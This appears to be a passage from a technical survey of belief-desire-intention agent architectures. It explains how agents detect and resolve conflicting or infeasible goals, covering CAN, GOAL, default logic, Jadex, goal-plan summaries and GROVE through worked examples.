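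Some systems use a language model but keep the plan library. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one such system, NatBDI, in which developers write the plans in a restricted form of English. A language-inference model then tests whether the agent's beliefs, also in English, imply that a plan's condition holds. AgentSpeak applies the same test but matches less flexibly. The description of NatBDI mentions no separate store of unadopted desires and no comparison between goals, so two landing requests could both pass the test, as they did in the AgentSpeak program.

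Agiollo and Omicini also describe two frameworks from 2025, by Frering and colleagues and by Gatti and colleagues, in which people give a BDI agent its goals in ordinary language. A language model translates what they say, and the agent then plans using symbolic methods. Their survey equates desires with goals in these systems and calls them "attainable", but it reports no option generation and describes no check for conflicts. Such an interface makes it easier for several people to instruct the agent, and their instructions may conflict.

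### A vocabulary that keeps the attitudes apart

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal vocabulary for describing agents' mental states. In this ontology, nothing can be both a desire and an intention, and goals form another class. Every intention must fulfil some desire, but a desire need not lead to an intention. The ontology can therefore record a request for 19:01 as a desire even if the system never adopts it.

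It does not check whether intentions conflict. Zuppiroli and colleagues deliberately left out an axiom for this so that agents can have incompatible intentions "before committing", and they rely on a separate reasoner to find the contradiction. This fits poorly with their definition of an intention as a commitment, because an attitude that an agent has before it commits would be closer to a candidate goal.

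The distinction also weakens when the ontology is connected to a running system. Zuppiroli and colleagues use SEMAS, a platform whose rules consist of a triggering belief, conditions and a list of actions. SEMAS turns both desires and intentions into rules of this kind. The data still distinguishes desires from intentions, but the platform executes both in the same way.

In the same paper, Zuppiroli and colleagues test whether the ontology helps a language model detect contradictions. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nine reasoning tests, with and without the ontology in the prompt. With the ontology, the model found inconsistencies it had otherwise missed in two tests, and its conclusions in the other seven were unchanged. In one test, both versions flagged checking into a hotel while at home as impossible, but only the version with the ontology flagged buying water filters while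 at work. The second objection is questionable, since people can order filters from their desks. This test also checks whether each task suits its location, not whether two desires conflict. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it does not fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's design.

### A check before adoption

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that agents based on generative models use an explicit "adoption filter" to decide when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or approval by a person. This keeps goals separate from intentions, but the paper again merges desires with goals by describing desires as "admissible goals". The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding software has to adopt, monitor and revise them according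 to explicit rules.

The filter would stop the AgentSpeak program from moving directly from event to intention. To catch the conflict, it would also have to compare each candidate with the agent's existing intentions and the other waiting candidates, because a person who saw only one request at a time could reasonably approve two that conflict.

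## What goes wrong when desires conflict or cannot be achieved

The AgentSpeak program that cleared two aircraft to land a minute apart ran without an error. Both plans were applicable and both finished, but the combination was dangerous. Winikoff writes in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that most agent platforms cannot detect when two goals interact, so an agent can interfere with itself. This can happen even when the agent's goals are consistent.

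### Intentions that undo each other's work

Suppose that a robot has to scan a sample in the laboratory and deliver a parcel to the office. It could do these jobs in either order. The system forms an intention for each, and each plan has two steps: drive to the room, then do the job. If the interpreter alternates between the intentions, the steps interfere:

| Turn | Intention | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
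| 1 | Scan | Drive to the laboratory | The robot is in the laboratory |
| 2 | Deliver | Drive to the office | The robot is in the office |
| 3 | Scan | Scan the sample | Fails, because the sample is in the laboratory |
| 4 | Deliver | Hand over the parcel | Succeeds |

If the system then tries the scan again, it will succeed, but the robot will have to make an extra trip. A programmer who tried to prevent the failure in turn 3 by having each plan check the robot's location before every step, and drive back if necessary, would make matters worse. The scanning intention would drive the robot to the laboratory, the delivery intention would drive it to the office, and the two would keep alternating, so the robot would never do either job.

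Reordering tasks does not help if the desires themselves conflict. Suppose one resident asks a household system to keep a window open for fresh air, and another asks it to keep the window shut for warmth. If the system restores each state whenever it fails to hold, it will open and shut the window indefinitely. If it instead treats each request as a goal to achieve once, it opens the window, drops that goal, then shuts the window and drops the other. It counts both goals as achieved, even though the first resident has no fresh air.

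### Running out of something both goals need

*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, gives the example of an agent with 50 units of energy. One of its goals has two necessary subgoals that take 25 units each, and another goal takes 20. The agent has enough energy for the second goal and either subgoal, which together take 45 units, but not for the second goal and both subgoals, which take 70.

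Suppose the system completes the first subgoal, turns to the 20-unit goal and then starts the second subgoal. Its energy falls from 50 to 25 and then to 5, so it cannot finish, and it has wasted the 25 units it used on the first subgoal. If it had refused the 20-unit goal, it would have had exactly enough energy for the other goal.

The problem arises because energy is consumable. Winikoff and colleagues distinguish consumable resources, such as food, from reusable ones, such as a chair. If the 50 units were space on a workbench and the two subgoals ran one after the other, the agent would never need more than 45 units at once. Reusable resources can cause a different failure, where one intention holds the only wrench while waiting for the drill, and another holds the drill while waiting for the wrench.

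An agent can also overspend on a single goal. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe a shopping agent whose user wants a book as cheaply as possible. The agent bids $35 in an eBay auction and asks a broker to look for a copy under $30, promising to buy if the broker finds one. The user then says that the book has to arrive by Monday, so the agent orders it from Amazon for $40. Just then, the eBay bid wins and the broker finds a copy for $28.

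The agent has committed $103 to three copies of one book, and the user can afford no more than $50. Each step was a reasonable way to get the book. The budget would cover any one of the purchases plus the $10 that Amazon may charge for cancelling, but not two purchases. If the agent had compared the total with the budget before placing the third order, it could have tried to withdraw from one of the other deals first.

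### Compatible goals with incompatible plans

Consistent goals can likewise lead to conflicting intentions, depending on how the agent chooses to pursue them, as Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues point out in *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a cat that wants to eat and to scratch the table. There is food on the table and on a shelf. If the cat plans to eat at the table, it can do both at once, but if it plans to eat from the shelf, the two intentions conflict. An interpreter that takes the first applicable plan in its library will cause this conflict whenever the shelf plan comes first.

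In an example adapted from John Horty and Martha Pollack, a traveller has to catch a flight at 4 pm and is considering a meeting beforehand. She can get to the airport by bus, which is cheap, or by taxi, which is faster. If the meeting is at the university at 2:30 and likely to run late, she can attend only if she takes the taxi. If it starts there at 3:30, attending will make her miss the flight even by taxi. If it is at the airport, attending costs her less than it otherwise would, because she is going there anyway.

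A program that compared only "catch the flight" with "attend the meeting" could not tell these cases apart. It would also need the meeting's location and end time, and the duration of each journey. If the program had chosen the bus before anyone mentioned the 2:30 meeting, it would have to change its plan for getting to the airport, but it could keep both goals.

### Giving up too early or too late

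When a plan fails, the system has to decide whether to pursue the goal another way. If the goal is procedural, the system can detect only that the plan failed, not whether the goal can be achieved.

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, imagine a thirsty agent that goes to a shop to buy a can of soda. The shop has no soda left, but it does have bottled water. They compare what agents in two languages might do:

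- An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole intention, including the goal of quenching its thirst, because the language allows an agent to abandon an intention as soon as it cannot take the next step.
- A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for the shop to get more soda, because CAN keeps a goal until it succeeds or meets a failure condition that the programmer has specified.

An agent that wants soda only to quench its thirst should buy water if it cannot get soda. The CAN language already has declarative goals, which describe the desired state, but these are not enough to produce this behaviour. Sardina and Padgham argue that the agent should hold on to a subgoal like getting soda less firmly than to the goal it serves. In their language, CANPLAN2, an agent whose plan is stuck switches to another plan if one can start. Otherwise, it may wait in case the obstacle is temporary.

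It would be sensible to drop the whole intention if there were nothing to drink anywhere, or to wait if the shop had no water but expected a delivery within minutes. A rule based only on whether the next step can run cannot distinguish these situations.

### Persistence in a changing world

In their 1991 experiments, Kinny and Georgeff measured how the best degree of persistence depends on how fast the world changes. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and later vanish. The agent earns points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and its effectiveness is the share of available points it collects. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed and how long the agent needed to plan.

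A *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity, while a *bold* agent finished its current plan before reconsidering. Like the robot that never replanned in Georgeff's later account, the bold agent did better than the cautious agent when the grid changed slowly and worse when it changed quickly.

To illustrate why, suppose that a hole is ten moves away and that planning takes as long as one move. The bold agent plans once and then moves ten times, while the cautious agent plans before every move. The table also includes an agent that plans once but stops if it sees that its target has vanished.

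| Agent | Time to reach the hole if it stays | Time spent on the hole if it vanishes after 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 11 | 11 |
| Cautious | 20 | 4 |
| Stops when the target vanishes | 11 | 4 |

Kinny and Georgeff also found that agents that responded when their target disappeared did better than agents that carried out their plan regardless. Persisting with infeasible goals does little harm if goals rarely become infeasible. When they often do, an agent can avoid much of the wasted effort by watching for the event that makes its current goal pointless. The experiments therefore do not show that an agent should constantly reconsider whether its goals are feasible.

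That event was easy to recognise in the simulation, since the agent could see whether its target was still there. It is harder to recognise that a headwind will make an aircraft late, or that a shop will not get more soda. The experiments did not test conflicting goals like those in the airport example. The agent pursued one hole at a time, and reaching one did not make another vanish, although the agent might run out of time to reach both. They also did not test what an agent should remember, because a vanished hole was worth nothing, so the agent lost nothing by forgetting it.

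### Missing a lucky success

A system without declarative goals can also fail to notice that it has already got what it wanted. Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table:

1. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table.
2. It reaches the chair, but a person moves the chair too far from the table.
3. The cat makes a new plan to jump to a shelf, walk along it and jump down to the table.
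4. On the shelf it finds some food, so it abandons the rest of the plan and eats.

A robot cat with a purely procedural goal could still switch to the second route if its library contained it. But it would walk past the food on the shelf and continue to the table, because its instructions were to complete the route.

Winikoff and colleagues also consider what would happen if the person moved the food instead of the chair. The cat would reach the table as planned but find no food there. A system that treats a completed plan as an achieved goal would then stop looking for food, even though the cat was still hungry.

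To avoid both mistakes, they give the goal a success condition (the cat is where there is food) and a failure condition (there is no food), and have the system check for both while the plan runs. At the start of their sample run, the cat has not yet looked around and has no belief about where any food is. If the program treats every fact it has not recorded as false, the failure condition will be met and the program will drop the goal before the cat has looked. The programmer therefore has to define the failure condition so that it holds only if the cat believes there is no food.

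### Requests that leave no record

People's requests are often worth remembering, unlike the vanished holes in Tileworld. In *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith give the example of a user who wants to interview Alice at 9 am on Monday and Bob at the same time.

If the scheduling plan requires a free slot and the programmer has written no plan for refusals, the system discards the request for Bob once it has booked Alice, and it does nothing if Alice later withdraws. The AgentSpeak program with the separation check discarded QF003's request in the same way.

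If the system had stored both requests and compared them, it could have told the user about the conflict immediately, and she might have moved Bob to 10 am. Without that comparison, it could report only that a plan did not apply. Jason's commands for suspending and resuming a goal would not help here, because the system never adopted a goal of interviewing Bob.

*A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) proposes an assistant framework that allows for users who delegate inconsistent or infeasible tasks. A designer cannot expect users to remove the conflicts themselves, since they may not know what they have already asked for or what else the agent is doing.

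Even a consistent and feasible request can be a mistake. Thangarajah and colleagues describe an office worker who asks her assistant to buy a laptop, forgets about it and asks again the next day. The assistant can buy both laptops, and the purchases don't conflict. But office workers rarely need two laptops in two days, so the assistant should ask whether she really wants another. To do this, it has to remember the first request after fulfilling it, but Rao and Georgeff's interpreter loop removes a desire once it has come true.

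### How far careful programming helps

A programmer can prevent many of these failures without changing the language. According to Sardina and Padgham, most BDI systems assume that if the system uses preconditions to make each choice as late as possible, and tries alternatives when a plan fails, it will eventually succeed if success is possible. Winikoff and colleagues also accept that the behaviour of their declarative goals can be reproduced in existing BDI systems with maintenance conditions, which the system monitors while a plan runs.

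Such measures would prevent the failures in several of the examples above. If driving to the laboratory and scanning the sample were a single uninterruptible plan, the robot could not leave to make the delivery between the two steps. If fresh air had priority over warmth, the window would stay open. A precondition could keep the robot from starting a task it does not have enough energy for.

These fixes work best when one person writes all the plans and knows which will run together. They become less reliable when a system combines plans that people wrote separately.

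In the energy example, the system has 25 units left when it turns to the 20-unit goal, so a precondition requiring 20 units would let it go ahead. That would leave only 5 units for the other goal, which still needs 25. To prevent this, the precondition would have to require 20 units beyond what all other intentions still need. The programmer cannot know that amount when writing the plan, because it depends on which other intentions are active and how far each has progressed.

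Making plans uninterruptible prevents harmful interleaving but also useful interruptions. If the robot cannot stop scanning, it cannot respond to a fire alarm. An uninterruptible plan may also call a subplan, written by another author, that waits for a tool. If a second intention is holding the tool, that intention cannot run to release it, and the whole system stalls.

Priorities determine which of two conflicting goals to drop, but not whether the conflict could be avoided. If eating has priority over scratching, a system that has chosen the shelf plan may cancel the scratching, even though the cat could have done both at the table. Priorities also mean little if programmers assign them on different scales, for instance if one reserves the highest level for emergencies and another gives it to every customer request.

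Trying another plan works only if the failed attempt leaves the alternatives open. The robot cannot recover the energy it has spent, and the shopping agent cannot back out of a winning bid without damaging its reputation. A goal that was achievable at the start may no longer be achievable when the system discovers the problem. Choosing as late as possible lets a system use its most recent information, but it does not reveal which later options an early step will remove. CANPLAN2 therefore also lets a programmer mark some goals as requiring the agent to plan before it acts.

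## Representing goals explicitly and detecting conflicts

A programmer cannot foresee every conflict, so researchers have looked for ways to let the system detect them itself. It can do this only if it stores the purpose of each goal as well as the steps towards it.

### Goals with success and failure conditions

Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, define such goals in a small language called CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation). A goal in CAN has the form

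Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

which means "achieve *s* using the plans *P*, and fail if *f* becomes true". The system tests *s* and *f* against its beliefs, and the programmer has to choose them so that they cannot both be true. Each plan in *P* has a condition that determines when the system may use it.

Suppose a robot has to open a jammed door. It can push the door or, if it has a crowbar, lever it open. Let *s* be "the door is open" and *f* be "the door is shut and the supervisor has called off the job".

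| What happens | Plan | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The door is already open | Never starts | Succeeds |
| Someone else opens the door while the robot is approaching | Stops early | Succeeds |
| The robot pushes and the door opens | Finishes | Succeeds |
| The robot pushes but the door stays shut | Finishes | Continues |
| The robot's arm slips and it cannot push | Fails | Continues |
| The supervisor calls off the job | Stops early | Fails |

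Only *s* and *f* can end the goal. If a plan fails, the robot tries another plan whose condition holds. If there is none, or if a plan finishes with the door still shut, the robot starts again with the full set of plans.

If someone had welded the door shut, the robot would keep trying forever, like the thirsty agent waiting for soda. The programmer therefore has to put into *f* a sign of impossibility that the robot can recognise, such as ten failed attempts.

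The choice of *f* also determines the agent's commitment strategy. The agent is blindly committed if *f* can never be true, single-minded if *f* becomes true when the agent believes that *s* cannot be achieved, and open-minded if *f* also becomes true when nobody wants *s* any more.

When one goal is part of the plan for another, the system monitors the conditions of both. Suppose the robot is trying to open a jammed door to deliver a parcel, and the recipient comes out by another door and takes the parcel. The delivery has succeeded, so the robot stops working on the jammed door even though it is still shut.

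Winikoff and colleagues designed the construct to meet five requirements, which they drew from earlier logics and languages:

- **Persistent.** The agent gives up a goal only when it has achieved the goal or has a good reason to drop it.
- **Unachieved.** The agent drops a goal as soon as the desired state holds, even if a plan is still running.
- **Possible.** The agent drops a goal when the failure condition becomes true.
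- **Consistent.** The agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time.
- **Known.** The agent has a record of its goals.

The rules for running a goal guarantee the first three requirements, although "possible" means only what the programmer wrote into *f*. To meet the fifth requirement, CAN adds the goal's two conditions to a list when the goal starts and removes them when it ends. These rules do not ensure consistency, so a CAN program could pursue one goal to open a window and another to shut it at the same time, unless something compares the entries in the list.

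### GOAL: conflicting goals at different times

The programming language GOAL permits conflicting goals. As de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues define it in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent has a set of beliefs, which must be consistent, and a set of goals that meets three conditions:

1. The agent does not already believe that any of its goals is true.
2. Each goal is consistent on its own.
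3. If a goal implies some other statement, and that statement meets the first two conditions, then it is also a goal.

None of these conditions requires two goals to be consistent with each other. An agent may have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies, because it can achieve one after the other.

Agglomeration and axiom K therefore do not hold in GOAL, so an agent can have the goals p and not-p without every other statement becoming a goal. GOAL resembles the monotony-only logic described earlier, except that a consequence of a goal is not itself a goal if the agent already believes it.

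A programmer who wants two things to be true together has to write them as a single goal. The shopping agent in de Boer and colleagues' example starts with the goal of having bought both Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Bratman's 1987 book. After it buys Dennett's book, it still has the combined goal and the goal of buying Bratman's. If the user had changed her mind about Bratman's book before either purchase, the program could have used the instruction `drop` to remove every goal that implies buying it, including the combined goal, while leaving the goal of buying Dennett's book.

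A GOAL agent can have both p and not-p as goals only while it has no belief about whether p is true. Once it finds out, it treats one of the goals as achieved and removes it. Suppose one resident wants a window open, another wants it shut, and the household system detects that it is open. The system cannot adopt the goal of opening the window, because it is already open. It adopts only the goal of shutting it, and then has no record of the first resident's wish. GOAL works better for the owner of the white door, who can have both a red door and a blue door as goals because the door is neither colour yet.

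GOAL would also accept both landing requests at the airport without detecting the conflict, since each is consistent on its own and neither flight has landed. By default, a GOAL agent is blindly committed, so after QF001 lands at 19:00, it would keep the goal of landing QF003 at 19:01 until the programmer's rules dropped it.

GOAL also does not decide which goal the agent should work on first. A program consists of rules that pair a condition on beliefs and goals with a single action, and the language guarantees only that the agent will keep considering every rule. If the trips home and to the movies each take several steps, the agent may take one step towards home and the next towards the movies. Winikoff and colleagues object that GOAL's plans cannot contain sequences of actions.

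### Default logic: several consistent sets

GOAL avoids contradictions by never combining separate goals, but this also blocks harmless combinations, such as a quiet office with a window. *Goals in Conflict* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) instead bases the meaning of goals on default logic, in which a rule applies unless it leads to a contradiction.

One can treat each goal as a default: add it to a set if it is consistent with what the set already contains. Consider again the three airport desires: *a* (QF001 lands at 19:00), *b* (QF003 lands at 19:01) and *s* (all landings are at least two minutes apart). Depending on which the system adds first, it ends up with one of three sets:

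- *a* and *b*
- *a* and *s*
- *b* and *s*

Logicians call such sets *extensions*. Goals can combine if and only if they belong to the same extension. The office worker therefore gets her quiet office with a window, and the system never has to accept *a*, *b* and *s* together.

The designer still has to decide which statements count as goals. If a goal only has to follow from one extension, then *a*, *b* and *s* are all goals. So is the negation of *s*, because landing the flights a minute apart would break the separation rule. If a goal has to follow from every extension, none of the three is a goal, and only weaker goals remain, such as landing at least one flight at its requested time.

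If the separation rule is a belief instead, each extension contains either *a* or *b*. The extensions correctly show the system's options but do not select one. The number of extensions can also grow quickly. Ten independent pairs of rival requests produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, extensions.

### Jadex: goals that wait

An agent in Jadex, a BDI platform from the University of Hamburg, can adopt a goal without actively pursuing it. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, describe a life cycle in which each adopted goal is in one of three states:

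- **Active.** The system looks for plans and runs them.
- **Option.** The system has decided not to pursue the goal for now, for example because another goal is more important.
- **Suspended.** The system cannot pursue the goal at present, because a condition attached to it does not hold.

Only active goals have to be compatible. The airport system could keep QF001's 19:00 landing active and QF003's 19:01 landing as an option. If QF001 diverted, the system would still have QF003's request and could activate it. A Jadex option is therefore closer to a desire or candidate goal, as defined earlier, than to a goal. Braubach and Pokahr use "adopted" in two ways. Their life cycle counts options as adopted goals, but their consistency requirement contrasts adopted goals with options.

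They also extend the life cycle to goals the agent cannot do anything about. A hiker who wants the rain to stop has what they call an *interest goal*. In PRS, a goal ends when the system runs out of plans for it, but in the extended version of Jadex, an interest goal can stay active without a plan. While it is active, the system will activate a conflicting goal only if that goal is more important than the interest goal. A *long-term goal* works the same way, except that the agent expects to find a plan later. The programmer must specify when the system should look for plans again and when it should drop the goal.

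The life cycle lets the system record its decision about a conflict, but something else has to detect the conflict. Leask, Alechina and Logan make a similar criticism, in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, of a more detailed life cycle that James Harland and others published in 2014. In that life cycle, an agent can adopt, drop, abort, suspend and resume goals, but an unspecified "deliberation function" decides when. A 2017 extension adds rules for the order of these operations, such as suspending all of a task's subtasks before the task itself.

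An agent may choose which goal to suspend based on how much work it has already done. In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) propose ways to measure this and have implemented them in CAN. With such a measure, a rover could finish a nearly complete task before starting a conflicting one.

### Summarising what a goal's plans will do

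To detect conflicts between plans, a system needs information about what they will do before it runs them. In *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003) provide this information by summarizing a goal's plans. According to Leask and colleagues, the summaries cover the necessary and possible preconditions and effects of the different ways to achieve a goal. When the agent adopts a new goal or subgoal, the system determines whether pursuing it is definitely safe, will definitely cause a conflict or may cause one. The system postpones the goal if pursuing it is not safe.

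The summaries come from a *goal-plan tree*. Each goal branches into the alternative plans for achieving it, and each plan branches into its actions and subgoals. The system needs only one plan for each goal, but it has to carry out every step of that plan.

Suppose that a robot in an office has to analyse a sample and then send the result. It can drive to the laboratory and use the scanner there, or it can stay where it is and use a portable kit, which needs the last test strip. The system fills in this table from the individual plans down to the whole goal:

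| Part of the tree | Definite effects | Additional possible effects | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory plan | Analysis complete, robot outside the office | None | 20 |
| Portable-kit plan | Analysis complete, no test strips left | None | 10 |
| Subgoal: analyse the sample | Analysis complete | Robot outside the office, no test strips left | 10–20 |
| Subgoal: send the result | Result sent | None | 5 |
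| Whole goal | Analysis complete, result sent | Robot outside the office, no test strips left | 15–25 |

The two analysis plans are alternatives, so the subgoal's definite effects are those that both plans have, and its possible effects are those that either has. Its energy requirement ranges from that of the plan that uses less energy to that of the plan that uses more. The whole goal requires both subgoals, so the system combines their effects and adds their energy requirements.

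Now suppose that the robot is also guarding the office until six, which takes 30 units of energy and requires it to stay there. Whether it has enough energy for both goals depends on its battery:

- With 60 units, it has enough whichever plan it uses, because the two goals need at most 55.
- With 50 units, it has enough if it uses the portable kit, which brings the total to 45, but not if it drives to the laboratory, which brings it to 55.
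- With 40 units, it does not have enough for both goals.

The laboratory plan also conflicts with guarding the office. With 50 units, the robot can use the portable kit and achieve both goals. With 60, it could also postpone the trip until after six. If someone else takes the last test strip, the robot can no longer use the portable kit. The system then has to update the summary to list leaving the office as a definite effect.

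The system adds up the energy because energy is consumable. For a reusable resource, such as a desk, it would record only the largest amount in use at one time.

A system can also use summaries to detect when pursuing one goal helps with another. Winikoff and colleagues mention that driving to the beach and driving to the garage may both require getting petrol. If the system detects this shared subgoal, it can stop for petrol once.

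### What the summaries miss

A summary may list a conflict as possible when it is unavoidable. Suppose the robot also needs the last test strip to check the air while it guards the office. The laboratory plan would take it away from its post, and the portable kit would use up the strip. Neither effect is definite, because each comes from only one of the plans, yet every way of analysing the sample before six causes a conflict. Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge that all the plans for two goals may conflict, and in their 2002 paper they were still working out how to identify such cases.

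They also compare subgoals only in pairs, which they consider sufficient for everything except resources. This is not always sufficient, since any two of the three airport desires are compatible but all three are not. A programmer could still expose this conflict by treating the runway as a reusable resource that each landing occupies for two minutes. QF001 would then need the runway from 19:00 to 19:02 and QF003 from 19:01 to 19:03, so they would overlap.

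In the worst case, the size of the summaries grows exponentially with the number of goals and plans. Shaw and Bordini therefore proposed avoiding summaries by translating the goal-plan tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as steps occur. In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) note that Thangarajah and others had published experimental results for the individual types of reasoning, which leaves open how well the types work together.

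Thangarajah and Padgham (2011), in *Computationally Effective Reasoning About Goal Interactions*, later studied both helpful and harmful interactions, and represented effects as true-or-false conditions. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, argues that earlier work had mechanisms for various kinds of interaction but no formal, extensible framework covering a range of them.

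### Revising a set of conflicting intentions

Once a system has detected a conflict, it has to decide what to change. Shapiro and colleagues define which revised sets of intentions are acceptable when the current ones cannot all succeed. They apply three principles, in order of priority:

1. Prefer intentions that can succeed in more circumstances.
2. Keep as many of the original top-level goals as possible.
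3. Change the means to those goals as little as possible.

One set of intentions *dominates* another if it succeeds in every environment in which the other does. An environment specifies what happens outside the agent's control, such as what a shop charges. A revised set must succeed in at least one environment, and no other non-empty set may strictly dominate it. From the sets that meet these conditions, the agent selects the largest and, among those, the ones closest to its original intentions.

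In one example, an agent has $1,700 for a laptop and a printer. It has already chosen to buy a Sony laptop in a shop, which may cost the whole $1,700. It could instead buy a Lenovo in a shop for at most $1,000, or a laptop on the web for at most $800. The printer will cost between $300 and $500.

If the agent could only drop intentions, it would have to give up either the laptop or the printer. Since it can also change its means, it can keep both goals:

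| Budget | Revision | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| $1,700 | Buy the Lenovo and the printer | $1,500 |
| $1,400 | Buy a laptop on the web and the printer | $1,300 |

With $1,700, the agent could also buy on the web, but switching to the Lenovo is a smaller change because it replaces only the choice of laptop, not the whole plan of going to a shop.

The order of the principles makes the agent very cautious. With $1,290, it would be $10 short if both items cost as much as possible. Under these definitions, it would give up one purchase, even if prices that high were very unlikely, because a single purchase is certain to succeed. Shapiro and colleagues accept that their ordering can give counterintuitive results. They note that a bolder agent would put the number of goals first, although this can also go wrong.

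They prove that an acceptable revision always exists, and that the agent abandons everything only if no non-empty set of intentions has any chance of success. If some non-empty set succeeds in every environment, so does every acceptable revision. They checked the propositions with a computer verification system but did not implement their definition. They do not specify what should trigger a revision or how to test whether a set of intentions will succeed. They also do not assign values to goals, so an agent that can keep only the laptop or the printer has no reason to prefer either.

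### Choosing among whole futures

Leask and colleagues combine detection and revision in GROVE (Goals Reified Over Valid Executions), a model in which the agent compares whole future courses of action. An *interleaving* is one way of carrying out the plans for some or all of the agent's goals, with the steps of different plans mixed together. It is *coherent* if no step destroys a condition that a later step needs.

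The robot in the earlier example has to scan a sample in the laboratory and deliver a parcel to the office. Each plan has two steps, and there are six ways to mix the four steps while keeping each plan's steps in order. Only two are coherent, those in which the robot finishes one plan before starting the other. In the other four, it leaves a room before doing its job there.

A GROVE agent repeats the following cycle:

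1. It updates its beliefs.
2. It adds newly requested goals and removes those that it has achieved or that someone has withdrawn.
3. It finds the most preferred coherent interleavings that are possible given its beliefs and that build on what it has already done.
4. It carries out the next action of one of them.

If the agent's goals change, the steps it has taken so far may no longer fit any of the most preferred interleavings. It then disregards as few of those steps as possible, so that it does not repeat useful work.

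An interleaving may leave out some goals, so GROVE can handle requests that cannot all be met. Suppose the programmer has declared that clearing QF001 for 19:00 makes the 19:01 slot unavailable. No coherent interleaving then includes both landings, and the agent follows the interleaving it prefers. It keeps the other request as a goal and can return to it if QF001 diverts. This solves the problem of requests that leave no record.

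Leask and colleagues prove that GROVE satisfies four rationality conditions proposed by Grant and others (2010): the agent's beliefs are consistent, its intentions are feasible given those beliefs, its intended goals are consistent, and it does not intend anything it believes it has already achieved. A fifth condition requires that no alternative set of intentions have a greater value once its cost is subtracted. GROVE does not assume numerical values and costs, but a designer who has them can use them to define the agent's preferences.

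They also prove that an agent with Harland and others' 2014 life cycle can reproduce anything a GROVE agent does, provided that nothing except the agent changes the world and its actions never fail. The reverse is not true, because the life cycle also permits behaviour that GROVE excludes as irrational.

These results depend on accurate descriptions of what each action requires and changes. GROVE also assumes that the designer has supplied the preferences, and it covers only goals to achieve something, not goals to maintain a state.

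A more basic difficulty is that a GROVE agent recalculates its best future at every cycle. Bratman introduced intentions to spare agents this effort. The agent commits to goals gradually, as its steps rule out some futures, and does not necessarily commit to a fixed set at the start. It may change course whenever a preferable future appears. A designer could discourage such changes by making the preferences favour work already in progress, but the agent would still have to do the calculation.

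### Searching a sample of futures

The calculation soon becomes impractical. Two plans of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in about 5.6 trillion. Alternative plans for each goal increase the number further.

Leask therefore proposes a bounded version of GROVE that examines only a sample of possible futures, and states conditions under which it still commits to a rational one. Sampling can work if enough of the possible futures are good. If 5% are good enough and the agent draws independently at random, 59 draws give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one in a million is good enough, it would need about three million draws for the same chance.

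Leask and colleagues briefly describe a more selective method used by Yao and others (2016), single-player Monte Carlo tree search. The system simulates different ways of interleaving its plans and uses the results to decide which intention to advance next. Monte Carlo tree search generally runs more simulations of choices that have led to good results so far, but still tries others occasionally. The system can stop after any number of simulations and use the best choice it has found, which suits an agent with limited time. But it may miss a good order of steps that the simulations rarely reach.

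Zatelli and others (2016) avoid the search by having developers annotate plans that conflict. This requires much less computation, but the developers have to foresee the conflicts.

### Unlikely successes and shared intentions

Shapiro and colleagues require at minimum that a set of intentions succeed in at least one possible environment. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024) questions whether possibility alone is enough. In its example, Theo wants to add buying a drink to his existing intentions. He could carry out all of them if he happened to receive free concert tickets, but this is unlikely. The paper suggests that a rational agent should not base its intentions on such an outcome.

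A natural alternative is to require that the intentions have a high enough chance of all succeeding together. This is stricter than checking each one separately. Ten independent intentions that each have a 95% chance of success have only about a 60% chance of all succeeding. An agent that required a 90% chance of joint success could hold only two of them. The rule would also stop Bratman's video-game player from intending to hit both targets, since she has no chance of doing so, but it would not stop her from trying for each.

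More recent work considers several agents at once. In *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues study how groups revise their commitments, in settings such as shared calendars, when new facts or constraints emerge. They define when a system of group intentions is coherent, using a logic that describes what coalitions of agents can bring about. Because a person may belong to several groups, a change to one group's plans can make another's impossible even if each group's own plans are consistent.

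### Guarantees, costs and declarations

The methods differ most in how much information they need about plans.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main computing cost | What the programmer declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | A goal ends only when its success or failure condition holds | Testing the conditions as plans run | Success and failure conditions |
| GOAL | Each goal is consistent on its own and not already believed true | Testing goals against beliefs | Goals, effects of actions on beliefs, rules for dropping goals |
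| Default logic | Each extension is consistent | Finding the extensions, which can be very numerous | Goals and the beliefs that make them conflict |
| Jadex life cycle | Goals the system is not pursuing remain on record | Little beyond the deliberation itself | Conditions for suspending goals, and a way to settle conflicts |
| Summaries | Warnings about many conflicts before they occur | Building and updating the summaries | Preconditions, effects and resource needs |
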